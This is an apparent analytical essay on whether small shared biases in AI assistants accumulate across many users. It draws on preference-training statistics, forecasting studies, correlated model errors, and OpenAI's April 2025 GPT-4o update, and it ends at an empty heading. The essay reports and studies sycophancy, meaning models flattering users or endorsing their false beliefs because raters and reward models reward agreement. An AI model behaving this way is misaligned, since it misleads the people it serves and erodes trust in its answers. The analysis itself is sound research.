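# Shared directional biases in AI assistants: whether small errors that point the same way add up

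## Systematic error, random error and how assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to answer questions, draft text and give advice. One model may serve many millions of people, and its answers have recognisable biases. Assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking, write at length, hedge on some questions and overclaim on others, and suggest much the same options to everyone. The bias in any single answer is usually slight, and the person asking gets more or less what they wanted.

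Suppose every assistant does nearly what its user wants and makes only small errors. Whether those errors cancel or add up across millions of answers depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random error varies from answer to answer, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it shrinks when many independent answers are averaged. Systematic error, or bias, is the part of an error that has the same sign and size on average, so more answers don't remove it. Bias in this sense doesn't imply prejudice. A kitchen scale that reads 5 grams heavy has a bias, and weighing the flour a hundred times won't fix it.

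### Preference training

The way companies train assistants gives some reason to expect bias. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further on judgements about answers, a stage called preference training. People pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer, though sometimes another model is used instead. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the common formulation, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. The developer then adjusts the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher. In this last step, whether an answer is true or wise matters only so far as the score reflects it.

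If raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 52 times in 100 (an invented figure), no individual rater would notice the habit. The reward model would still learn it, and the finished assistant would write slightly longer answers for everyone. Preferences that vary between raters, such as a taste for jokes, mostly cancel out. Preference training is therefore a kind of averaging that removes much of what is peculiar to each rater and keeps what they share. It can also amplify a shared bias, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 will illustrate.

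Training doesn't always rely on human comparisons alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has the model criticise and revise its own answers during training against a written set of principles. This probably changes the source of a bias more than whether there is one, because one model's interpretation of one text then influences every answer.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, training Claude even in quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. The company's example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in unusual cases where that doesn't serve the person. A model that learned this rule might generalise it into a habit of protecting itself from blame. If so, an accident in one part of training can affect answers on quite different subjects.

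### What an average keeps

Suppose each answer misses the right value by a bias b, which is the same every time, plus a random error. The random error averages zero and has standard deviation σ, which measures the typical size of the scatter. The random errors of any two answers have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together.

Average N answers and the bias comes through whole, at b. For the random part, the sum of N errors has a variance made up of N terms of σ² and N(N−1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

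σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

Suppose a bias is a tenth the size of the scatter, b = 0.1σ, and the random errors are independent. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces the standard deviation of the random part from σ to 0.01σ but leaves the bias at 0.1σ. The bias's share of the mean squared error therefore rises from about 1% in a single answer to about 99% in the average.

With the same numbers, nobody would spot such a bias from their own conversations. They would need about 100 independent answers for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the bias, and about 400 for it to shrink to half that size. They would also need to know the right answers, and nobody knows the right answer to a question like "should I leave my job?"

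Correlated errors tend to occur together, and even a very weak correlation is enough to make averaging much less effective. With ρ = 0.01 and the same 10,000 answers, the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.1σ, ten times what it would be if the errors were independent. The 10,000 answers are then equivalent to about 99 independent ones. Adding more barely helps because the first term in the bracket doesn't contain N. A million answers would still be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

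Assistants' errors are averaged across the population whenever the quantity of interest is a share or a mean, such as the proportion of people who vote for a measure or the average estimate of some risk. Errors that cancel in the average can still harm individuals. If an assistant wrongly persuades one person to quit a job and another to stay, the quit rate is still correct, but both people have had bad advice. A finding of no bias would therefore show only that the errors don't shift the population in any direction, not that they do no harm.

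### Why one model's accidents become its users' bias

For the users of a single model, correlated errors and bias are nearly the same problem. Suppose a company trained its assistant a thousand times, with different raters and a different random starting point each time. Some versions would favor renting a home slightly too much and others would favor buying slightly too much, and the average lean across all the versions might be zero. Viewed from before training, the lean of any one version is a random error.

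But the company releases one version, and every copy of it runs on the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Whatever lean that version happened to get is present in every conversation, and asking again doesn't draw a new one. For users, the accidental lean is therefore a constant bias. This is also why both worked examples ended at 0.1σ. When the accidental lean of a training run has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, the resulting correlation is exactly 0.01.

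Human advisers have biases too, and many are surely worse. But their biases partly differ from one adviser to another, so much of that bias behaves like random error across the population. When people consult the same widely used assistant instead, they are all exposed to the same biases.

Competition among developers might restore some of the variety. If four equally popular models each had an independent accidental lean of typical size 0.1σ, the net lean across all their users would typically be 0.05σ. Only the independent part of the lean shrinks this way. Any part that comes from developers using similar text, similar raters and similar training methods doesn't shrink at all. Releasing a new version of a model likewise changes only the accidental part of its lean, because retraining leaves the common causes in place.

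### Two kinds of direction

A fixed-direction bias pushes every user toward the same option or view, while a user-relative bias pushes each user toward the view they already hold. The obvious example of a user-relative bias is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or affirming a user more than the facts or sound judgment warrant. A sycophantic assistant can tell each of two people in a quarrel that they were right.

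A user-relative bias, which pushes people further toward the side they already favor, can widen the spread of opinion without moving the mean. If half the public stands at +1 on a question and half at −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A bias that moves each person 0.1 outward, to +1.1 and −1.1, leaves the mean at 0 but raises the standard deviation to 1.1. A researcher who tracked only average opinion would miss that the gap between the camps had grown from 2 to 2.2.

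If a fixed-direction bias pulls everyone a tenth of the way toward +1, the people already there stay put and the others move from −1 to −0.8. This time the mean changes, rising from 0 to 0.1, and the spread falls to 0.9, so the population has become more alike.

The distinction is slightly less clear when the starting point is uneven. If 70% of people begin at +1 and 30% at −1, the mean is 0.4, and the same outward push of 0.1 raises it to 0.44. An assistant that tells everyone they are right therefore moves the average towards the majority's side, even though it favours neither side.

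### From a bias to a shift in a population

A population-level shift is a change in the average or spread of beliefs or choices across many people. It takes four causal steps for a bias in some answers to produce such a shift.

1. **Shared direction.** The assistants that people use have to lean the same way. For a user-relative bias, this means that they all lean toward their own users.
2. **Uptake.** People's beliefs or choices have to change because of the answer. Advice that people read and ignore shifts nothing.
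3. **No full offset.** An offset is anything that cancels part of a bias: users who discount it, rival models that lean the other way, a friend who talks them out of it afterwards.
4. **Enough use.** Assistants have to figure in a large enough part of the decisions in question.

For a simple choice between options, the links multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that people consult an assistant on 20% of some kind of decision, and that the advice raises the share choosing a certain option from 50% to 55% among those who consult. Across the whole population, the share rises from 50% to 51%. If something offsets half the effect, the rise is half a percentage point, and if any link is zero, there is no rise. An experiment in which volunteers read an assistant's advice and change their minds establishes uptake under the experiment's conditions, but it can't by itself establish how many people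 seek such advice or what happens to the effect a month later.

A one-point shift is small, but across a million decisions it means 10,000 that went differently. For a share near 50%, a researcher comparing two independent surveys would need about 20,000 people in each for a 1-point change to reach twice its standard error. Opinion also moves for many other reasons between surveys, so the researcher couldn't tell from the surveys alone what caused even a clear change. Failing to detect a shift this small at the population level is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

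The multiplication leaves some things out. People who don't use an assistant talk to people who do, so the effect can spread beyond the 20%. Small biases can also compound when one answer feeds into the next decision. However, the 5 points have to be measured against what the person would have done otherwise. Someone who switches from a slanted website to a slightly less slanted assistant moves closer to the truth, and if enough people do the same, so does the population.

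### Who raises the worry

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even incremental AI development could gradually erode human influence over the systems a society depends on, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. They think the danger could grow out of current trends and incentives, without openly hostile machines or any single transformative advance. They therefore expect prevention to take substantial effort, including research, regulation and international coordination.

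This claim is about who makes decisions, and biased answers are at most one part of it. An assistant with no bias could still displace people from decisions. Both worries involve many steps in the same direction, each tolerable on its own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios that focuses on their mechanisms, finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI alongside gradual human disempowerment. It seems just as reasonable to ask for the mechanism behind the smaller claim about biased answers, and the four links are an attempt to supply one that evidence can disprove.

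Anthropic, Claude's developer, writes that because so many people with different needs send Claude messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. The exercise is meant for requests that a few people might misuse, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The same reasoning applies to advice, because a slight bias in one reply is repeated in the replies to all 1,000 users.

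In its discussion of honesty, Anthropic says that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society much more than one individual doing the same. It lists a homogenisation of views among the outcomes it wants to avoid. Elsewhere it gives scale as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment, since errors can compound or repeat across conversations and become harder to correct. It also asks Claude not to be sycophantic. Together, these passages cover both fixed-direction and user-relative bias. They are evidence of what a developer intends and fears, but they don't measure how Claude behaves, and Anthropic warns that training may fall short of the document.

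The most direct statement of the adding-up argument is *The importance of AI character* (March 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson. They argue that the dispositions companies give their AI systems will have a large effect on society. By character they mean stable behavioural dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations, and they count the instructions and filters around a model as part of it. They compare AI companies, at least in a fast transition to human-level AI, to whoever decides on hiring for humanity's entire future workforce.

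MacAskill and Davidson see two ways the impact could be large. The first is through rare situations with very high stakes, such as an attempted coup. Their essay, republished as Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, includes a head of state who wants to seize part of an allied country. In one version, her AI chief of staff praises the plan and gets to work, and in the other it pushes back. A single answer may decide a case like that, so there is no averaging across answers. The second is through common, low-stakes exchanges, such as a user asking how to vote. They argue that even if each interaction has a modest effect, the total across hundreds of millions of them could be enormous.

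The second claim needs qualifying because a total across a hundred million people can be large even if each person has moved only slightly. A slight average movement matters little for some outcomes, but it can change the result of a close vote. The claim also depends on the errors sharing a direction. With b = 0.1σ, the biases in 10,000 answers sum to 1,000σ, while independent random errors sum to roughly 100σ in either direction, so most of the total comes from the bias.

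### Would competition and human control prevent it?

MacAskill and Davidson set out the main case against their own view. They note that competition will limit which characters companies can offer, because a company has to satisfy customers, the public and perhaps the military. Competition might force all systems into a narrow range, or it might lead to assistants that users can customise to their tastes. Human instruction further limits how much an assistant's character matters. Character has little effect on tasks with checkable answers, and users who know what they want can ignore pushback, rewrite the instructions or fine-tune the model (train it further themselves). In MacAskill and Davidson's example, an AI adviser might slightly influence how an AI company splits its computing power between safety research and making systems more capable, but people would still make the decision, and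 market forces and the leadership's priorities would matter far more.

In terms of the four links, this is an argument for low uptake and strong offsets. It is probably right about the computing example, where the people deciding are experts with money at stake, but it is less convincing about users who have no firm view. MacAskill and Davidson's first reply is that the constraints are loose. Companies with quite different cultures survive, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ in meaningful ways. People also often hand over a task without a fully specified goal. For example, someone asking whom to vote for may have only weak opinions about the candidates and about how to think the question through. They would accept many kinds of answer, so their instructions hardly constrain the one they get.

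However, differences between companies make biases less likely to add up, since models that lean differently can offset one another. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that these differences may be limited, because there will probably be only a handful of leading companies, whose approaches may be correlated because they copy what seems to work. Researchers can measure how similar the leans of rival models are, but the argument can't settle this in advance.

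Their second reply is that some improvements have almost no downside. Markets put little direct pressure on how a system behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are rare, and a user who finds an assistant's encouragement to reflect mildly annoying won't switch products over it. The third is that the constraints themselves depend on earlier AI systems. People are still forming their expectations of AI, and the systems they have already used will shape those expectations. Each generation of models also helps develop the next. If this is right, an early bias could outlast the model that introduced it, though MacAskill and Davidson present this as a plausible mechanism and have no example of it happening. A fourth reply, about working out in advance what governments would accept from powerful AI, is less relevant to everyday answers.

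The harder problem for the optimistic side is in the counterargument itself. MacAskill and Davidson say competition may produce sycophantic systems or customisable ones, and neither seems to offset a shared bias. A market that rewards agreement pushes rival models in the same direction, and an assistant that adapts to its user's tastes could replace a fixed-direction bias with one whose direction depends on the user. Competition should correct errors that customers notice and dislike, such as a wrong train time, but it is much less likely to correct an answer that is slightly too kind to the person who asked for it.

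## Forecasts from many models: an error that averaging does not remove

Forecasting is a good place to look for biases that add up, because researchers can compare forecasts with what happened. If a model gives each of many bills a 70% chance of passing, researchers can count how many pass and see whether the forecasts run high or low.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) pooled forecasts from twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The 31 yes/no questions came from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The tournament ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and drew 925 human forecasters. Its questions ranged from whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza to whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000. The researchers put each question to each model three times within 48 hours of the question opening, so the outcome could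 not have been in any model's training text. The pooled forecast was the median of all the models' answers.

The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The pooled models scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study had too few questions to rule out a gap of up to about 0.08.

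### What pooling removed and what it left

The twelve models scored between 0.15 (GPT-4) and 0.38 (Cohere's Coral) and averaged 0.23. Pooling improved on that average by about 0.03. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 with web search and Google's Bard beat the pool.

A classical result, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies to language models, explains such a gain. When forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 50% and 70% to an event that doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.49, which average 0.37, while the squared error of their pooled forecast of 60% is 0.36. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. So pooling removes error only to the extent that the models disagree, and it doesn't reduce an error they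 all share.

Schoenegger's models seemed to share an upward bias. Their 1,007 forecasts had a mean of 57.35% and a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved "yes". The forecasts were about 12 points too high on average, and averaging them would not remove that error.

A median can behave differently, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that theirs counteracted the lean. Their evidence is that the pool did about as well as the human crowd, but that is a comparison of total accuracy, not of the lean. In their own calibration analysis (a comparison of forecast probabilities with how often the events happened), the pooled forecasts were still too high. A median limits the effect of a few models with extreme forecasts, like Coral, but it doesn't correct a lean that most models share.

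The upward bias made the score only slightly worse. If the pooled forecasts were also 12 points too high, the bias contributed 0.12², or about 0.015, to the score of 0.20. A pool can score nearly as well as a human crowd and still have a bias that would matter to anyone adding up its forecasts.

Thirty-one questions are too few to establish the lean, however. If the forecasts had been calibrated, about 18 questions should have resolved "yes", give or take two or three, so the actual count of 14 could easily be due to chance. Several questions also concerned the same war, so their outcomes may not be independent. All twelve models are now outdated, so the case for a lasting lean depends on later work.

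### The lean toward "yes" in later models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, then averaged each model's signed errors (forecast minus outcome). All three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points respectively. Even the smallest of these averages is more than four standard errors from zero. This is a single-author preprint, and because the questions were already settled, the models may have seen some outcomes in training. But that should have made their errors smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the bias.

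*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that questions written from news articles tend to be about things that happened, since newspapers seldom report, for example, that schools stayed open. A model that leans toward "yes" would therefore score better on such questions than it should.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, avoid the problem by asking every question both ways. They gave sixteen models from eight providers 60 short scenarios and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. The two answers should add up to 100, and the researchers call the excess the skew:

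skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Fourteen of the sixteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). The average skew is about 7.5 points across all sixteen models and 9.5 without the two Claude models, so their negative skews offset only a small part of the other models' positive skew.

A positive skew seems better described as a lean toward "yes" than as optimism, the term Cho and Koshiyama use. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would be very optimistic but have a skew of zero. GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of 13.1, gave both success and failure a probability of about 56% or 57% on average.

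A model's lean toward "yes" favours whichever outcome the question names, so whether the errors add up depends on how people tend to phrase questions about a subject. If half of users ask whether house prices will rise and half ask whether they will fall, the lean mostly cancels across users. If nearly everyone asks whether their business will succeed, the lean pushes nearly all the answers toward success and becomes a fixed-direction bias on that subject.

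The lean isn't universal either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models lean toward "no" when researchers turn other tasks into yes/no questions, and a later section describes a lean toward "no" in moral dilemmas. Later training seems to matter a lot. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training raised the skew in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen models.

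Spiro also looked for a population-level shift. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and checked whether the human crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts. It had moved slightly toward them, but it had also moved toward the truth, and after he adjusted for that, there was no clear sign that the models had influenced it. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used the crowd's first forecast after 1 February 2023, which gave people little time to change their habits. These forecasters had little reason to defer to a model, since their crowd scored 0.084 on the full set of questions and the best model scored 0.161 (lower is better). The result is therefore weak evidence about people who know less about forecasting.

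### Correcting a lean whose direction is known

Averaging uses only the forecasts. Recalibration also uses past outcomes, so it can remove an error that every forecast shares. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p):

log-odds(corrected p) = a × log-odds(p) + b

The researcher chooses a and b to fit questions that have already resolved, then applies them to new ones. A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which corrects hedging. The constant b moves every forecast up or down, which corrects a lean. In Schoenegger's data, setting a = 1 and b = −0.49 would bring a forecast of 57% down to 45%, one of 80% down to 71% and one of 10% down to 6%. (With 31 questions, nobody should trust that value of b.)

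Most recent work on AI forecasting has been more concerned with hedging. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, found that Platt scaling improved accuracy by moving forecasts toward 0 and 1. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied this correction to a different set of forecasts, with a fixed at √3 and no b, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This kind of correction helps only if the forecasts are closer to 50% than they should be. It can also make a lean worse. For example, with a = √3, a forecast of 57% becomes 62%.

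The error can also vary by subject. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. The paper corrects for this by adding a separate constant for each source.

Recalibration also needs scores that distinguish good cases from bad ones. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) studied models that check other systems' work and approve it too readily. Platt scaling, a recalibration method, reduced the models' measured bias only from 29 to 28 because nearly all their scores were at the top of the scale.

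Telling the model about its bias takes less effort. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 about optimism, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as roughly a third of its skew.

A developer or a careful user can probably correct much of the shared bias in forecasts if they have a record of similar questions with known outcomes. Such records seldom exist for personal advice.

### Do models from different companies err together?

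Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

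Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed with each other only 2 percentage points more often on Helm and about 7 points more often on HuggingFace. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found the same pattern in a narrower field. Models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

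The comparison with chance probably overstates how alike the models are. It assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to include a plausible one, and human candidates often choose the same one too. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, especially for the best models, though the errors are still shared whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the excess may not all be error.

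Models can give similar answers even to open-ended requests, which have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They turned the answers into numerical representations of meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to the same request from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

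Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. They found that even when such answers express different ideas, their similarity score is about 0.7. About 20% to 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues use for high similarity. A real effect remains, because the share of same-request pairs above 0.8 was two to three times as high in the original study.

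The river metaphor also remained common in the challenge by Schaeffer and colleagues, appearing in 80.5% of the time metaphors they collected from fifteen models. But it is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it unaided. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" submissions.

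### Why shared errors need not have a direction

Two models that give the same wrong answers have correlated errors, but those errors may not point in a consistent direction across questions. Suppose both models overestimate the population of Peru by 10% and underestimate that of Chile by 10%. Their errors match perfectly, yet average zero across the two countries. Multiple-choice errors have no sign, because choosing B instead of C is neither too high nor too low on any scale.

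Models can also share a lean without having correlated errors. A correlation coefficient subtracts each model's average error before comparing the rest, so a constant lean of 12 points in every model doesn't affect it. Spiro's models had errors correlated at 0.77 on average, but that figure wouldn't reveal a lean, and it overstates how much the models have in common. He calculates errors by subtracting each question's outcome, 0 or 1, from every model's forecast, which alone makes the errors correlate. Two forecasters independently picking numbers between 30% and 70%, for example, would also have highly correlated errors.

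To show that models' errors share a direction, a researcher needs a scale that means the same thing on every question, such as the probability of "yes" or the amount of risk an answer recommends. Each model's signed errors must average to something other than zero, and the sign must be the same across models. Where there is no right answer, the researcher has to compare the models' answers with what people would choose without an assistant. Asking each question and its opposite separates a lean toward an outcome from a lean toward "yes". Spiro's average errors are not zero, and Cho and Koshiyama's skews show the lean toward "yes", but the results of Kim and Jiang show only similarity between models.

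### Asking several assistants for a second opinion

Agreement between assistants is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems. Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions (an invented figure) and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, as on Helm. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 9% of the time. Agreement still helps, since each assistant alone is wrong 20% of the time, but the error rate is more than four times what it would be if their errors were independent.

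Adding more assistants and taking a vote may not help much. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement among models is probably more useful than their vote, because it shows that at least one model is wrong and that the question is worth checking against a source. Asking one assistant to mark another's answer is a weaker check, since Kim and colleagues found that model judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

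When the forecast is a probability, asking the opposite question in a fresh conversation helps. If an assistant gives a plan a 70% chance of working and, asked separately, a 45% chance of failing, the second answer implies a 55% chance of working, and the average is 62.5%. Averaging cancels a bias toward "yes" if it is equally strong in both answers, but it doesn't remove optimism about the plan, which raises the first answer and lowers the second.

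A second forecast helps more when its errors have different causes from those of the first. Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts, which made both models more accurate. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median was more accurate still.

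## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how training rewards agreement

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published around the same time.

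The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. It believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the new signal probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had first explained the problem more simply, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

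This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in behavior came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and how much from the update's other changes.

### What the tests missed

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

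The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the signal OpenAI had just added to training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. If users' ratings favour agreement, a more agreeable model will do better in both training and the test.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them personalise the model more.

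OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is some evidence for the optimistic view that developers correct errors users dislike. But the change was large and sudden, and people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. A shift a tenth of the size would probably have passed the same tests and might still be in the model.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Well before the incident, researchers suspected that training on human feedback made assistants sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

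Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. In each, a rater had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these differences. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

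They also examined the reward model behind Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won almost half the time. Training on these scores had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning (the stage in which the developer adjusts the model to score higher), but some sycophancy was present before that stage, so preference training is unlikely to be the only source.

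Those assistants are all obsolete now, but a more recent study re-examined the preference data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF with two other datasets. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally.

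| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

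Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% or 53% in the third. Much of this preference comes from cases where the user is right, so the agreeable answer is also the accurate one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters teach models to flatter.

That seems right, but the data could still be harmful. As they note, a model trained on many valid claims and many rewards for agreeing may learn that agreement is generally rewarded. The Chatbot Arena figure is also worrying, because moral or interpersonal claims that don't hold up are just what a person might bring to an assistant after a quarrel.

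### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A modest preference among raters can become a larger one in the finished model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.)

They treat the trained model as a reweighted version of the original model. Let r be the score of an answer and β the strength of optimisation, which sets how far training may move the model from its starting point to raise scores. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones.

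Now take a user who has signalled a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The result is:

agreeing share after training − agreeing share before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average. Both are calculated over the answers the model gave before training. The average on the right is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls. The weight e^(βr) is larger for answers with higher scores, and training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than answers overall.

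Suppose that 30% of the untrained model's answers agree with the user's mistake, that each of these scores 0.5 higher than each of the others, and that β is 2. An agreeing answer then has e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, times the weight of any other. Its new share is

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 0.54

The model now agrees with the mistake 54% of the time, up from 30%. The covariance formula gives the same rise, since the covariance (about 0.36) divided by the average weight (about 1.52) is 0.24.

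In the usual formulation, a score gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. If they choose it only 52% of the time, the gap is just 0.08, but this still raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 33% with β = 2, and to 49% with β = 10. How sycophantic the model becomes therefore depends on both what raters like and how hard the developer optimises.

The effect also depends on the model's starting point. If the model agreed with the mistake only 1% of the time before training, training with the gap and strength from the first example would raise that to less than 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model nearly always gives the same answer, whatever the user thinks. The effect should be largest on questions where the model could easily give either answer, which probably include a lot of requests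 for personal advice.

The scores depend on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the agreeing answers have a slightly lower average score than the corrections. Under weak optimisation, a model trained on these scores would become less sycophantic. The effect of strong optimisation is harder to predict, because a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the result and even reverse it.

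### Testing the prediction

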